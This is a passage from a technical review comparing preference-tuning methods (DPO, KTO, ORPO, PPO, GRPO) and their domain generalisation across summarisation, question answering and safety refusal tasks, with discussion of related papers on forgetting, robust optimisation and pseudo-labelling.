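| Safety | Requests about cybercrime, 12,300 comparisons | Requests about violence and physical harm | 26 / 23 tokens |

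The three shifts differ in kind. News summaries differ from Reddit summaries in topic, length and style. Cooks and engineers may want different explanations, so in the second task the standard for a good answer may change. In the safety task the topic changes, but a good answer to a harmful request is still a refusal that suggests something safer.

For the first two tasks, GPT-5-nano compares the model's answer with a reference, either the dataset's summary or the forum answer people preferred. For safety, an OpenAI moderation model checks the answers for harmful content. This check doesn't measure usefulness, so a model that refused every request could pass it.

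### What each objective learns from

**KTO** (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) uses the same score $s(y)$ as the DPO loss, which is positive when training has made an answer more likely, but it needs no pairs. Each training example is a single answer with the label "desirable" or "undesirable". In the form that Karouzos and colleagues give, the loss is

$$\begin{cases} -\log \sigma(s(y)) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ -\log\big(1 - \sigma(s(y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

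The original method also subtracts a baseline from $s(y)$. This baseline is an estimate of how far the model has moved from its reference overall. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose theory of how people weigh gains and losses inspired it.

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the winner's and loser's scores, so it can fall even while the winner becomes less likely, as long as the loser's probability falls faster. But the KTO loss above for a desirable answer always rises when that answer becomes less likely.

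**ORPO** (odds-ratio preference optimisation) combines SFT and preference tuning in one loss and has no reference policy:

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \;-\; \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_w)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_l)}\right), \qquad \mathrm{odds}(y) = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$. Karouzos and colleagues write the second term with a plain ratio of probabilities, which is nearly the same when both are small. The first term is the ordinary SFT loss on the winner, and the second raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's. The team set $\lambda$ to 0.1, so the second term is only about 0.07 if the two answers start out equally likely. ORPO is therefore mostly SFT on the winners, with a mild push away from the losers.

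**PPO** maximises the standard objective from the first section, so each sampled answer earns its reward minus the KL penalty. To decide whether that is good or bad, PPO also trains a value network, which predicts how much reward to expect. The actual reward minus the prediction is the advantage $A$. Let $\rho$ be the answer's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. PPO then raises the average of

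$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)$$

where "clip" holds $\rho$ between the two limits. The team's setting for PPO was $\epsilon = 0.1$. Once a good answer has become 10% more likely than when the model sampled it, raising its probability further earns nothing until the next round of sampling.

**GRPO** (group relative policy optimisation) uses the same clipping but has no value network. It samples a group of $G$ answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

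$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the reward model scores four summaries of a post at 2, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. GRPO makes the first summary more likely and the last less likely, and gets no signal from the middle two. Like PPO, it subtracts a KL penalty.

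| Objective | One training example | Who wrote the answers | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | A prompt with a better and a worse answer | People or other models, before training | Yes |
| KTO | A prompt with one answer, marked good or bad | People or other models, before training | Yes |
| ORPO | A prompt with a better and a worse answer | People or other models, before training | No |
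| PPO | A prompt with a sampled answer and its reward | The model itself, during training | Yes |
| GRPO | A prompt with a group of sampled answers and their rewards | The model itself, during training | Yes |

In source-only training, all five objectives depend on the same human judgements, because the reward model for PPO and GRPO also learns from the source comparisons.

### From Reddit to news

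The table gives win rates for summarisation. Every model except the base model and ORPO first went through SFT on Reddit summaries. ORPO already contains an SFT term, so its row shows the range over two runs, one with a separate SFT stage and one without.

| Training, all on Reddit data | Llama: Reddit | Llama: news | OLMo: Reddit | OLMo: news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.0% | 16.0% | 41.8% | 39.1% |
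| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% | 43.1% | 39.0% |
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 40.7% | 41.7% |
| KTO | 79.0% | 41.0% | 41.4% | 40.0% |
| ORPO (two runs) | 61–64% | 35–48% | 40–67% | 41–54% |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | 48.2% | 41.7% |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 51.1% | 42.8% |

The evidence for over-specialisation comes from Llama's generalisation gaps. DPO's win rate is 31.8 points lower on news than on Reddit, and KTO's is 38.0 points lower. GRPO's is only 3.8 points lower, and PPO's is 15.4 points higher. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the offline methods overfit to features of the Reddit data.

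But DPO, PPO and GRPO are almost equal on news, where the highest and lowest differ by 1.6 points. That could easily be chance. If the test set had 500 articles, for example, each win rate would have a standard error of about 2 points. DPO has the larger gap because it did so well on Reddit, beating GRPO by 27 points. A team would therefore lose almost nothing on news by choosing DPO, and would do much better overall if it also needed Reddit summaries.

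Most of DPO's gap also existed before any tuning. The base Llama model scored 29 points lower on news than on Reddit. SFT and DPO together raised its Reddit score by 45 points and its news score by 42, so the gap grew by less than 3 points. The gain on news is too large to have come from fitting only the peculiarities of Reddit.

KTO fits the claim better, gaining 19 points over SFT alone on Reddit but only 5 on news. ORPO's better run was still 11 points behind GRPO on news. Two of the three offline methods therefore transferred worse than the online methods, and the third transferred about as well.

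The objectives were trained with different learning rates, which makes the gaps harder to interpret. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was $10^{-5}$ for DPO and ORPO, $10^{-6}$ for PPO and GRPO, and $8 \times 10^{-7}$ for KTO. Different objectives often need different learning rates, so using unequal ones isn't necessarily a mistake. But DPO's was ten times GRPO's, and with a lower rate DPO might have ended with a lower Reddit score and a smaller gap. The learning rate can't fully explain the gaps, since KTO had the lowest rate and the largest gap.

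### PPO's low score on Reddit

The PPO model was trained on Reddit posts, using a reward model trained on Reddit comparisons, yet its Reddit score fell from 59.6% after SFT to 44.3%. Its news score rose by 24 points over the same training.

Karouzos and colleagues suggest that PPO may have made the model forget some of what it knew about the source domain. But forgetting usually happens when a model trains on something else, and this model was still training on Reddit posts. It may instead have learned to write summaries that the reward model overrates and GPT-5-nano judges to be poor. The reward model's faults would not explain PPO's result on their own, because GRPO's Reddit score rose slightly even though it also used a reward model trained on Reddit comparisons.

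Neither account explains why news summaries improved. PPO might have moved the model from a casual Reddit style towards a more formal one, which would hurt it on Reddit and help it on CNN/DailyMail. The weak CNN/DailyMail references may also have contributed. Training on news comparisons and testing on Reddit would help separate these explanations, but the team tested each task in only one direction.

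### Tuning without SFT first

The team also applied the offline objectives directly to the base models, skipping SFT. For Llama, this lowered DPO's news score from 58.1% to 38.3% but raised KTO's from 41.0% to 51.1%. On Reddit, DPO lost 5 points and KTO gained 2. SFT on Reddit summaries therefore had a large effect on news performance, helping DPO and hurting KTO.

DPO may have done worse because its reference policy, a base model that had never trained on Reddit summaries, was a poor match for the source of the answers in the pairs. Rafailov and colleagues recommend a reference policy that matches that source. But KTO also uses a reference policy, so by the same argument it should have done worse too. With one run per setting, some of the 10-point gain could be variation between training runs.

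### Small gaps on OLMo

Source-only DPO hardly changed OLMo, so its gap of −1.0 is not evidence of good transfer. The tuned model's Reddit score was 1 point lower than the base model's, and its news score was 3 points higher. KTO had much the same effect.

The two online methods improved scores a little more. GRPO raised the Reddit score by 9 points and the news score by 4, and PPO raised them by 6 and 3. Their gaps are therefore larger than DPO's, the reverse of the Llama result. One of the two ORPO runs improved far more, reaching 67.3% on Reddit and 54.0% on news. It produced the best news summaries but has the largest OLMo gap in the table, so choosing a model by the smallest gap would rule it out.

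OLMo can learn from these comparisons with DPO. When the SFT data also included news summaries (an adaptation covered in the next section), DPO on the same Reddit comparisons raised its Reddit score to 88%. The flat source-only result therefore probably comes from that training setup rather than from a limit of the model or the method.

### From engineering questions to cooking questions

Question answering shows hardly any drop between domains. The table uses the same layout as the one for summarisation.

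| Training, all on AskEngineers data | Llama: engineering | Llama: cooking | OLMo: engineering | OLMo: cooking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 54.6% | 61.4% | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| SFT | 60.7% | 60.1% | 61.3% | 64.4% |
| DPO | 60.7% | 61.5% | 60.3% | 57.5% |
| KTO | 64.2% | 61.5% | 61.3% | 57.0% |
| ORPO (two runs) | 54% | 51–58% | 53–60% | 48–57% |
| PPO | 55.1% | 58.1% | 61.0% | 58.2% |
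| GRPO | 54.9% | 62.0% | 61.5% | 58.3% |

Karouzos and colleagues suggest that readers of both forums value clear and direct answers, so what a model learns from the engineering forum also helps it answer cooking questions. The cooking scores give only weak support for this. Llama's base model already won 61.4% of comparisons on cooking questions, and no source-only training raised that by even 1 point. SFT on engineering answers raised OLMo's cooking score by 7 points, but the score after preference tuning was at least 6 points lower than after SFT alone. Skipping SFT made little difference, since no DPO or KTO score moved by more than about 3 points. The gaps between the domains are small mostly because preference tuning did little to improve scores in either one.

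One example from the study shows a difference that the win rate may not reflect. A user asks why recipes call for vegetables under a roasting turkey, and whether string beans would do instead. The base Llama model answers that the vegetables flavour the gravy. After DPO on engineering data, the model instead says that they stop the bird from sticking, soak up fat and prevent smoke and flare-ups. The judge often scored such answers as helpful, although a cook might have wanted to hear about flavour.

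### Why learning from its own answers might help a model

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between offline and online methods to the answers each learns from. An offline method fits a fixed set of source-domain answers and may pick up features that distinguish good answers from bad ones only in that domain. An online method adjusts answers the model already tends to give, and a KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point. But the penalty alone doesn't distinguish online from offline methods, because DPO and KTO, both offline, also have a reference policy.

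Two 2025 papers on forgetting give better evidence on the effect of training a model on its own answers, which researchers call on-policy data. In the first, *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used either SFT or GRPO to teach Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, new skills in mathematics, science questions and tool use. They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested them on the new skill and on six unrelated benchmarks. GRPO models learned the new skill with almost no loss elsewhere, while SFT models lost more of their old abilities as they improved at the new one.

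GRPO differs from SFT mainly in two ways. It trains on the model's own answers, and it learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. To find out which difference mattered, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the science questions.

| | Learns from good answers only | Learns from good and bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed answers** | SFT | SimPO, a relative of DPO with no reference policy |
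| **The model's own answers** | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |

The 1–0 Reinforce method samples answers and trains only on the correct ones. It retained old skills about as well as GRPO, whereas SimPO behaved like SFT. The retention therefore came from on-policy data rather than negative examples. It also could not have come from a KL penalty, because these experiments used none.

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that on-policy training moves a model towards the correct policy closest to its original one, as measured by KL divergence. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly 60% of the time, gives correct answer A 30% of the time and gives correct answer B 10% of the time. If it samples answers and keeps only the correct ones, it moves towards giving A 75% of the time and B 25%. That policy has a KL divergence of 0.92 from the original, the lowest possible for any policy that is always correct. If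 an SFT dataset contains only answer B, the model moves towards giving B every time, which is also always correct but has a divergence of 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove their claim for simple cases with right-or-wrong rewards and policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes GRPO.

They also found that KL divergence on the new task predicts how much a model forgets. A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across methods in a small image-recognition experiment, and 71% for the language models. In the image experiment, they also calculated which correct labels were closest to the network's existing predictions. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so fixed data can work well if it resembles what the model already does.

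In the second paper, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with other tasks and with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they report these changes in percentage points after training on one task:

| Training task | SFT: gain on the task | SFT: average loss on other tasks | GRPO: gain on the task | GRPO: average loss on other tasks |
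|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

A negative loss means a slight improvement. When Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty from GRPO, the balance between learning and forgetting stayed about the same except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training began still caused severe forgetting, but SFT on fresh answers that the model wrote at the start of each pass through the data caused little or no forgetting. Chen and colleagues disagree with part of *RL's Razor*, however, because KL divergence did not always predict forgetting in their experiments.

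These results make it plausible that online methods disturb a model less, but they don't explain the results on news. Base Llama won only 16% of comparisons on news, so it had little skill there to forget, and DPO raised that score to 58%. Neither paper tested why improvement on Reddit carries over to news. Their GRPO runs also rewarded answers that could be checked for correctness, whereas the Sheffield team used a reward model that can make mistakes. PPO also lost 15 points on Reddit, which we would not expect if training a model on its own answers protected its skills in every setting.

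### Other evidence on which objectives transfer

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026), a paper at a student workshop of the computational linguistics conference EACL, compares mostly the same methods but gives a different ranking. The researchers tuned LLaMA 7B with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO, using general instructions from AlpacaFarm and safety comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset behind the Sheffield safety task. A larger Llama model judged whether each answer was at least as good as a reference.

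The methods were about equally factually accurate on familiar instructions, so the size of the drop in factuality on new instructions is a fair guide to transfer. At temperature 1.0, the factuality score on AlpacaEval fell by 10 points for DPO, 13 for KTO, 16 for ORPO and 19 for PPO. All three offline methods therefore transferred better than PPO, the online method.

The offline methods differed in their safety results. The table shows how often each model complied with a harmful request. The first column uses test requests from the dataset that supplied the training comparisons, and the other two use requests from different datasets.

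| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF (familiar) | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, no safety data | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| Best-of-16 | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |

KTO was about as safe as PPO on the familiar requests, but on DataAdvisor it complied with a third of the harmful requests, while PPO and DPO complied with about 2%. The judge's verdicts on harmful requests are fairly reliable, since human annotators agreed with 98% of them. All the methods rarely refused harmless requests, so DPO and PPO were not safer simply because they refused everything.

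Janiak and colleagues suggest that ORPO transfers poorly because of the SFT term in its loss. ORPO's modest results with Llama in the Sheffield experiments fit this explanation, since the SFT term made up most of the loss there. Best-of-16 used PPO's reward model but could only choose among answers from an SFT model that had no safety training. Its high rates suggest that a reward model trained on safety data isn't enough if the model writing the answers seldom refuses.

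Learning rates may account for part of the disagreement between the two comparisons. Janiak and colleagues gave PPO a learning rate ten times DPO's, and PPO's factuality fell more on new instructions. In the Sheffield experiments, DPO's learning rate was ten times PPO's, and DPO had the larger drop. This is only suggestive, because the tasks, models and amounts of training also differ. Learning rates also don't explain KTO's result in the workshop paper, where it had the same learning rate as DPO but was much less safe on new requests.

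Neither team tested a model with more than 8 billion parameters. Karouzos and colleagues note that larger models may generalise differently or resist forgetting better. Kirk and colleagues had earlier found that the generalisation gap shrank with model size more clearly for RLHF than for SFT, so the ranking of methods could also change with scale.

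## Adapting with target-domain text but no new preferences

Source-only training does not use the target-domain texts that most teams already have. Karouzos and colleagues tested SFT on these texts, either together with source texts (mixed SFT) or alone (target-domain SFT).

### Why the SFT stage matters to later tuning

The SFT model is the starting point for preference tuning and, for every objective except ORPO, the reference policy as well.

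Under the formula for the optimal policy, tuning multiplies the SFT model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, so an answer that the SFT model almost never generates can stay rare. If a good summary earns 0.5 more reward than a poor one and $\beta = 0.1$, tuning multiplies the odds of the good summary by $e^5$, or about 148. That raises its probability to 99% if the SFT model is equally likely to generate either summary, but only to about 1.5% if the SFT model generates the good one once in 10,000 attempts.

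This calculation applies only to prompts in the preference data. When those are all Reddit posts, the KL penalty does not directly preserve what the model learned about news during SFT. SFT on news alone also produces a reference policy that poorly matches the pairs of Reddit summaries, so mixed SFT is a compromise.

### Llama's summaries

The table gives Llama's win rates after each kind of SFT, and again after DPO on the Reddit comparisons.

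| SFT data | After SFT: Reddit | After SFT: news | After DPO: Reddit | After DPO: news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 59.6% | 36.1% | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| Reddit and news | 61.6% | 57.3% | 87.7% | 68.5% |
| News | 66.2% | 54.9% | 67.8% | 56.8% |

Adding news summaries to the SFT data raised the news score by 21 points without lowering the Reddit score. DPO then raised the news score another 11 points to 68.5%, the highest of any model in the study trained without synthetic data.

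After SFT on news alone, DPO added less than 2 points in either domain. Two other results count against the obvious explanation, a mismatch between the reference policy and the Reddit pairs. DPO applied directly to the base Llama model, which had no SFT on Reddit either, reached 85% on Reddit. OLMo, given SFT on news alone and then DPO, reached 91%.

SFT on news produced better Reddit summaries than SFT on Reddit did, which is also odd. GPT-5-nano may simply favor fuller, news-style summaries over the casual ones that Reddit users write for their own posts.

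The benefit on news varied with the preference objective. The next table shows win rates on news only, with columns labelled by SFT data. All preference tuning used Reddit comparisons.

| Preference tuning | Llama: Reddit | Llama: mixed | Llama: news | OLMo: Reddit | OLMo: mixed | OLMo: news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.1% | 57.3% | 54.9% | 39.0% | 40.4% | 38.2% |
| DPO | 58.1% | 68.5% | 56.8% | 41.7% | 66.9% | 60.4% |
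| KTO | 41.0% | 55.4% | 56.4% | 40.0% | 62.1% | 58.7% |
| ORPO | 35–48% | 57.0% | 57.1% | 41–54% | 56.6% | 43.7% |
| PPO | 59.7% | 58.1% | 60.1% | 41.7% | 42.9% | 43.0% |
| GRPO | 58.8% | 60.7% | 63.1% | 42.8% | 55.9% | 52.1% |

With Llama, adding news text to the SFT stage (mixed SFT) helped KTO and ORPO a great deal but made little difference to PPO and GRPO, which already scored close to 60% without it. Even after mixed SFT, KTO and ORPO scored no higher than mixed SFT alone, so using them to tune on Reddit comparisons added nothing on news. Only DPO gained much from both mixed SFT and preference tuning.

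Mixed SFT is a safer choice than target-domain SFT. Where target-domain SFT did better, it led by at most 2.4 points, while mixed SFT led by 12 points with DPO on Llama and by 13 with ORPO on OLMo.

### OLMo, cooking questions and safety

SFT alone barely changed OLMo's score on news summaries. The base model scored 39.1%, and all three SFT models were within about 1 point of that. But the choice of SFT data made a large difference after DPO, when the news score was 41.7% with SFT on Reddit and 66.9% with mixed SFT. A team that tested only the SFT models would have wrongly concluded that training on news summaries didn't help.

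The study doesn't explain this delayed effect. OLMo's SFT used a learning rate eight times Llama's and batches a quarter of the size, so the difference between the two models' results may not come from the models themselves.

In question answering, target-domain SFT had a small and inconsistent effect. Excluding ORPO, its effect on the cooking score, compared with source-only training, ranged from a 3-point loss (KTO on Llama) to a 7-point gain (PPO on both models). SFT on cooking answers with no preference tuning scored 64.9% for Llama and 66.7% for OLMo. No OLMo model tuned on engineering comparisons matched that 66.7%, so for OLMo the cooking answers were best used for SFT without preference tuning.

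Changes of a few points mean little on this task. Three people judged 60 answers to cooking questions, and their agreement with GPT-5-nano ranged from 62% to 80%. They agreed with each other 77% of the time.

The win rate may also miss a real improvement. When asked why vegetables go under a roasting turkey, the source-only DPO model generated an answer about smoke and flare-ups. After mixed SFT, the DPO model's answer was that the vegetables make a good base for stock and gravy, which is closer to what a cook would say. But its cooking score was almost 3 points lower than the source-only model's.

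Safety, where the shift is from cybercrime to violence, is the clearest case of target-domain text doing harm. For KTO, the share of answers about violence that passed OpenAI's moderation check fell on both models:

| SFT data, before KTO on cybercrime comparisons | Llama | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 70.5% | 76.5% |
| Cybercrime and violence | 64.1% | 65.0% |
| Violence | 60.9% | 59.3% |

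GRPO on OLMo also lost 3 to 4 points when the SFT data included answers about violence, probably because those answers were poor. The dataset's labels record which of two answers is safer, but the safer one can still be harmful, and SFT trains a model to reproduce its examples whether or not they are good. After SFT on data that included violence, Llama passed the check only about 40% of the time. The news summaries were at least attempts at the right task, but many of the answers about violence may have been examples of what the model should avoid.

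### The order of the stages

A team could also train on the two kinds of text one after the other instead of mixing them. Karouzos and colleagues tried both orders with Llama. They also added a stage of SFT on Reddit between SFT on news and DPO. The last two rows repeat single-stage results for comparison.

| Training stages | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on news, then SFT on Reddit | 67.2% | 56.4% |
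| SFT on Reddit, then SFT on news | 61.0% | 35.2% |
| SFT on news, then DPO on Reddit | 67.8% | 56.8% |
| SFT on news, then SFT on Reddit, then DPO on Reddit | 91.9% | 65.6% |
| SFT on news only | 66.2% | 54.9% |
| SFT on Reddit only | 59.6% | 36.1% |

The extra stage before DPO raised the news score by 9 points and the Reddit score by 24. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that this stage brings the model back to summarisation before DPO, which fits the advice to match the reference policy to the answers in the preference pairs. Mixed SFT followed by DPO did slightly better on news, at 68.5%, with one fewer stage.

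The effect of order is harder to believe. A model trained on Reddit and then on news summaries scored 35.2% on news, almost 20 points lower than one trained only on news summaries. It should have done about as well, or better if the Reddit stage taught it something useful. Karouzos and colleagues argue that early training on the target gives the model a stable foundation in its style, and that late training on the target erodes summarisation skills learned from Reddit.

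But even forgetting everything learned from Reddit would not explain a fall to 35.2% on news, because a model with no SFT on Reddit scored 54.9% there. The Reddit score, where forgetting should be most visible, was slightly higher than after SFT on Reddit alone.

In both domains, each two-stage model scored within 2 points of a model trained only on its first stage, although the most recent training normally has the most influence. One explanation is that the second stage hardly changed either model, but then SFT on Reddit before DPO should have made little difference, and it made a large one. Another is that the results for the two orders were accidentally swapped. Each model would then resemble one trained only on its last stage, as expected if later training makes a model forget earlier training. The paper contains no other sign of such a mistake, and a single failed run is also possible.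 The result needs repeating before anyone uses it to choose an order.

### Tuning for the worst plausible shift

Mixed SFT requires knowing the target domain and having text from it. Distributionally robust optimisation, an older statistical technique, requires neither. It trains a model to do well on the worst case within a set of possible shifts. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) applies it to DPO.

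Let $z$ be one training example, consisting of a prompt, two answers and a label for the better one. Let $P^o$ be the distribution that produced the training data, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ the DPO loss on one example. The robust objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{P:\, D(P, P^o) \le \rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

The inner maximum finds the distribution on which the current model does worst, among all those within a distance $\rho$ of the training distribution. The outer minimum adjusts the model to do better there. Setting $\rho$ to zero gives ordinary DPO.

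Xu and colleagues use two measures of distance $D$. With KL divergence, the worst case gives more weight to the examples that the model gets most wrong. Suppose four pairs have losses of 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.4, for an average of 0.6. With a radius of 0.14, the worst case gives the last pair 49% of the weight instead of 25%, and the weighted average rises to 0.87. The other measure, Wasserstein distance, depends on how much probability must move between examples, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other, so the set can also contain examples that differ slightly from the training data. In practice, this version penalises a model whose loss changes sharply when an example changes a little.

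The radius is a guess about how far future data will differ from the training data. If it is too small, the real shift falls outside the set, and if it is too large, training guards against shifts that will never happen. In the example with four pairs, a radius of 1.39 is enough to put all the weight on the last pair. If that pair is difficult only because a labeller clicked the wrong button, the model trains entirely on a mislabelled pair.

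An even wider set could include every possible label reversal. For a pair whose scores differ by $s$, the worst-case loss is then the larger of $-\log \sigma(s)$ and $-\log \sigma(-s)$. Its minimum is 0.693, at $s = 0$, where the model's preference between the answers is the same as its reference's. The policy with the lowest worst-case loss would therefore be the SFT model, with no preference tuning.

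Using known groups is one way to keep the set narrow. Xu and colleagues describe an earlier method that takes separate preference datasets for different groups and optimises for the worst weighting of them. Their own method needs only one dataset, but it has to define the set by distance alone.

In their main experiment, they trained instruction-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on pairs labelled by ArmoRM, a reward model that scores several qualities of an answer. They tested the models on different qualities from those used in training. They report that ordinary DPO got worse under this change and that both robust versions consistently did better. The change is in what counts as a good answer, and text from the target domain reveals little about that.

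The method is less suited to a change of topic. With a fixed dataset of Reddit comparisons, the KL version can only give some comparisons more weight than others, so it can prepare a model for news only to the extent that some Reddit posts already resemble news.

Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, prove that the error in the learned parameters shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/2}$ for the two robust versions of DPO, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. This matches the known rate for ordinary preference tuning under favourable conditions, and at this rate halving the error takes 4 times as many comparisons. Xu and colleagues had proved only a rate of $n^{-1/4}$ for the same two methods, which would take 16 times as many. The slower rate therefore came from their proof and not from the methods. Both proofs assume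 a simplified model whose answer probabilities depend on a fixed list of features.

Sahu and Wells also propose an online method. It builds on REBEL, a reinforcement learning algorithm that needs neither PPO's clipping nor its value network. At each step $t$, the current model $\pi_t$ samples two answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. REBEL then chooses the next model to minimise

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_t(y_1 \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_t(y_2 \mid x)}\right] - \big[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big]\right)^2$$

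where $\eta$ controls the size of the step. If the first answer scores 1 point higher and $\eta = 0.5$, the error is zero when the first answer has become $e^{0.5}$, or 1.65, times as likely relative to the second as it was before. The robust version minimises the worst-case average of this error over a set of shifts. Sahu and Wells define the set with Wasserstein distance, KL divergence or a third measure, chi-squared divergence.

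The tests of robust tuning covered emotional tone, several qualities scored by ArmoRM, and conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness outside the training domain. The reported results were better than those of earlier robust and non-robust methods, including on mixtures of preferences absent from training. None of these tests compares robust tuning with mixed SFT, so they don't show which a team should choose when it already has target-domain text.

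### What must be covered for preferences to generalise

The guarantees for both robust methods assume that the training data cover the relevant features of answers. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) shows what this kind of assumption involves in ordinary RLHF.

They describe each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ by a list of numbers $\phi(x,y)$, its features, and assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of them, with weights $\theta^*$. Training has to find these weights from $n$ prompts. What it can learn depends on how much the features vary among the answers to each training prompt, which the following matrix measures:

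$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_i)}\big[\phi(x_i, y)\big]$$

The gradient of the training objective is $V(\theta^* - \theta)$, the matrix times the remaining error in the weights. If a feature never varies among the answers to any training prompt, its component of the gradient is zero and its weight keeps its initial value.

Suppose the features of a summary are its length, its accuracy and whether it names the official responsible for a decision. Reddit posts about relationships involve no officials, so the third feature never varies among the candidate summaries. News readers may care about it a great deal, but the model will not learn this from these posts, however many the team adds.

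The feature-coverage condition rules this situation out. For any prompt and answer, including new ones, it must be possible to write the features as

$$\phi(x,y) = V\, b(x,y) + \epsilon(x,y)$$

where $b$ is any list of coefficients and $\epsilon$ is the part that training didn't cover. The size of $\epsilon$ must shrink at least as fast as $1/n$. Li and colleagues prove that the tuned model's shortfall from the best possible policy then shrinks at a rate of about $n^{-1/2}$, however many features there are.

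Features that vary only slightly in training take many prompts to learn. The main coverage-dependent part of the bound is inversely proportional to the smallest non-zero variation in $V$. If that variation is ten times smaller, all else equal, the same guarantee requires about 100 times as many prompts.

The theorem covers new prompts from the same population as the training prompts, not a move from one domain to another. It also assumes that the true rewards are known, whereas real reward models make mistakes. Li and colleagues tested it only in simulations, and they warn that human preferences may not be a weighted sum of features.

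Even so, the condition shows a limit of adapting with text alone. SFT on news can make the model more likely to name officials, because the human-written summaries name them. But rewarding the model for naming them requires judgements of news summaries, from people or from another model.

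## Pseudo-labelling the target domain with a larger model

Karouzos and colleagues used a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, to supply the missing target-domain preferences. This teacher is an open Meta model about nine or ten times the size of the two students. On all three tasks, the best target-domain scores in the study came from students trained on the teacher's answers. It is harder to say why, because the teacher's text differed from the human text in several ways at once, and the judge that produced the win rates strongly favours the teacher's text.

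### From a news article to a preference pair

The teacher received each news article with a short instruction to write an accurate, comprehensive, well-structured and suitably concise summary. It wrote three summaries per article at a temperature of 0.7, each up to 512 tokens long. The team paired every non-empty summary with the human-written summary from the dataset and always labelled the teacher's summary as preferred.

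For example, suppose the dataset has one human summary, H, of an article about a council's vote on a bridge, and the teacher generates three more, T1, T2 and T3. This gives three pairs: T1 over H, T2 over H and T3 over H. No pair compares two of the teacher's summaries, so the data contain no information about which of them is best.

Each training method uses the pairs in its own way.

| Method | What it learns from |
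|---|---|
| SFT | The article and the teacher's summary |
| DPO, ORPO | The article and both summaries, with the teacher's as the winner |
| KTO | Two separate examples: the teacher's summary, marked desirable, and the human one, marked undesirable |
| PPO, GRPO | The student's own summaries of news articles, scored by a reward model that learned from the pairs |

Both SFT and preference tuning used this synthetic data, so the method did not use the human comparisons of Reddit summaries. Instead, it always treated the teacher's text as better than the human text.

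For cooking questions, the researchers instructed the teacher to give advice with the same four qualities. For harmful requests, they gave it much more detailed instructions to decline to give dangerous content, acknowledge what the user might need, suggest legal alternatives and be informative instead of just refusing. Much of the standard for a good safety answer therefore came from the researchers' prompt.

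### Other ways to label by machine

Pseudo-labelling is an older technique, common in image recognition. Classically, researchers train a classifier on labelled source images, such as catalogue photos of furniture, and run it on unlabelled target images, such as phone snapshots. They then use its predictions as labels for further training. Some predictions will be wrong, so researchers often keep only the confident ones. For example, they might keep a snapshot rated 97% likely to be a chair and drop one rated 55% chair and 45% stool. *Efficient Pre-Trained Features and Recurrent Pseudo-Labeling in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* notes that earlier work had not properly solved the problem of generating confident labels.

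The Sheffield procedure has no such filter, since it marks every non-empty answer from the teacher as preferred. Its labels also depend only on whether the teacher wrote the text, whereas a classical pseudo-label is predicted by a model trained on human labels in the source domain, so it carries some information from those labels.

AI feedback is closer, because it also uses a large model in place of human labellers. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical case, the preference data for the open model Tülu 3. Several strong models answered 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o scored the answers. The highest-scoring answer to each prompt became the winner of a pair, and a lower-scoring answer became the loser. The scoring alone cost about $10,000.

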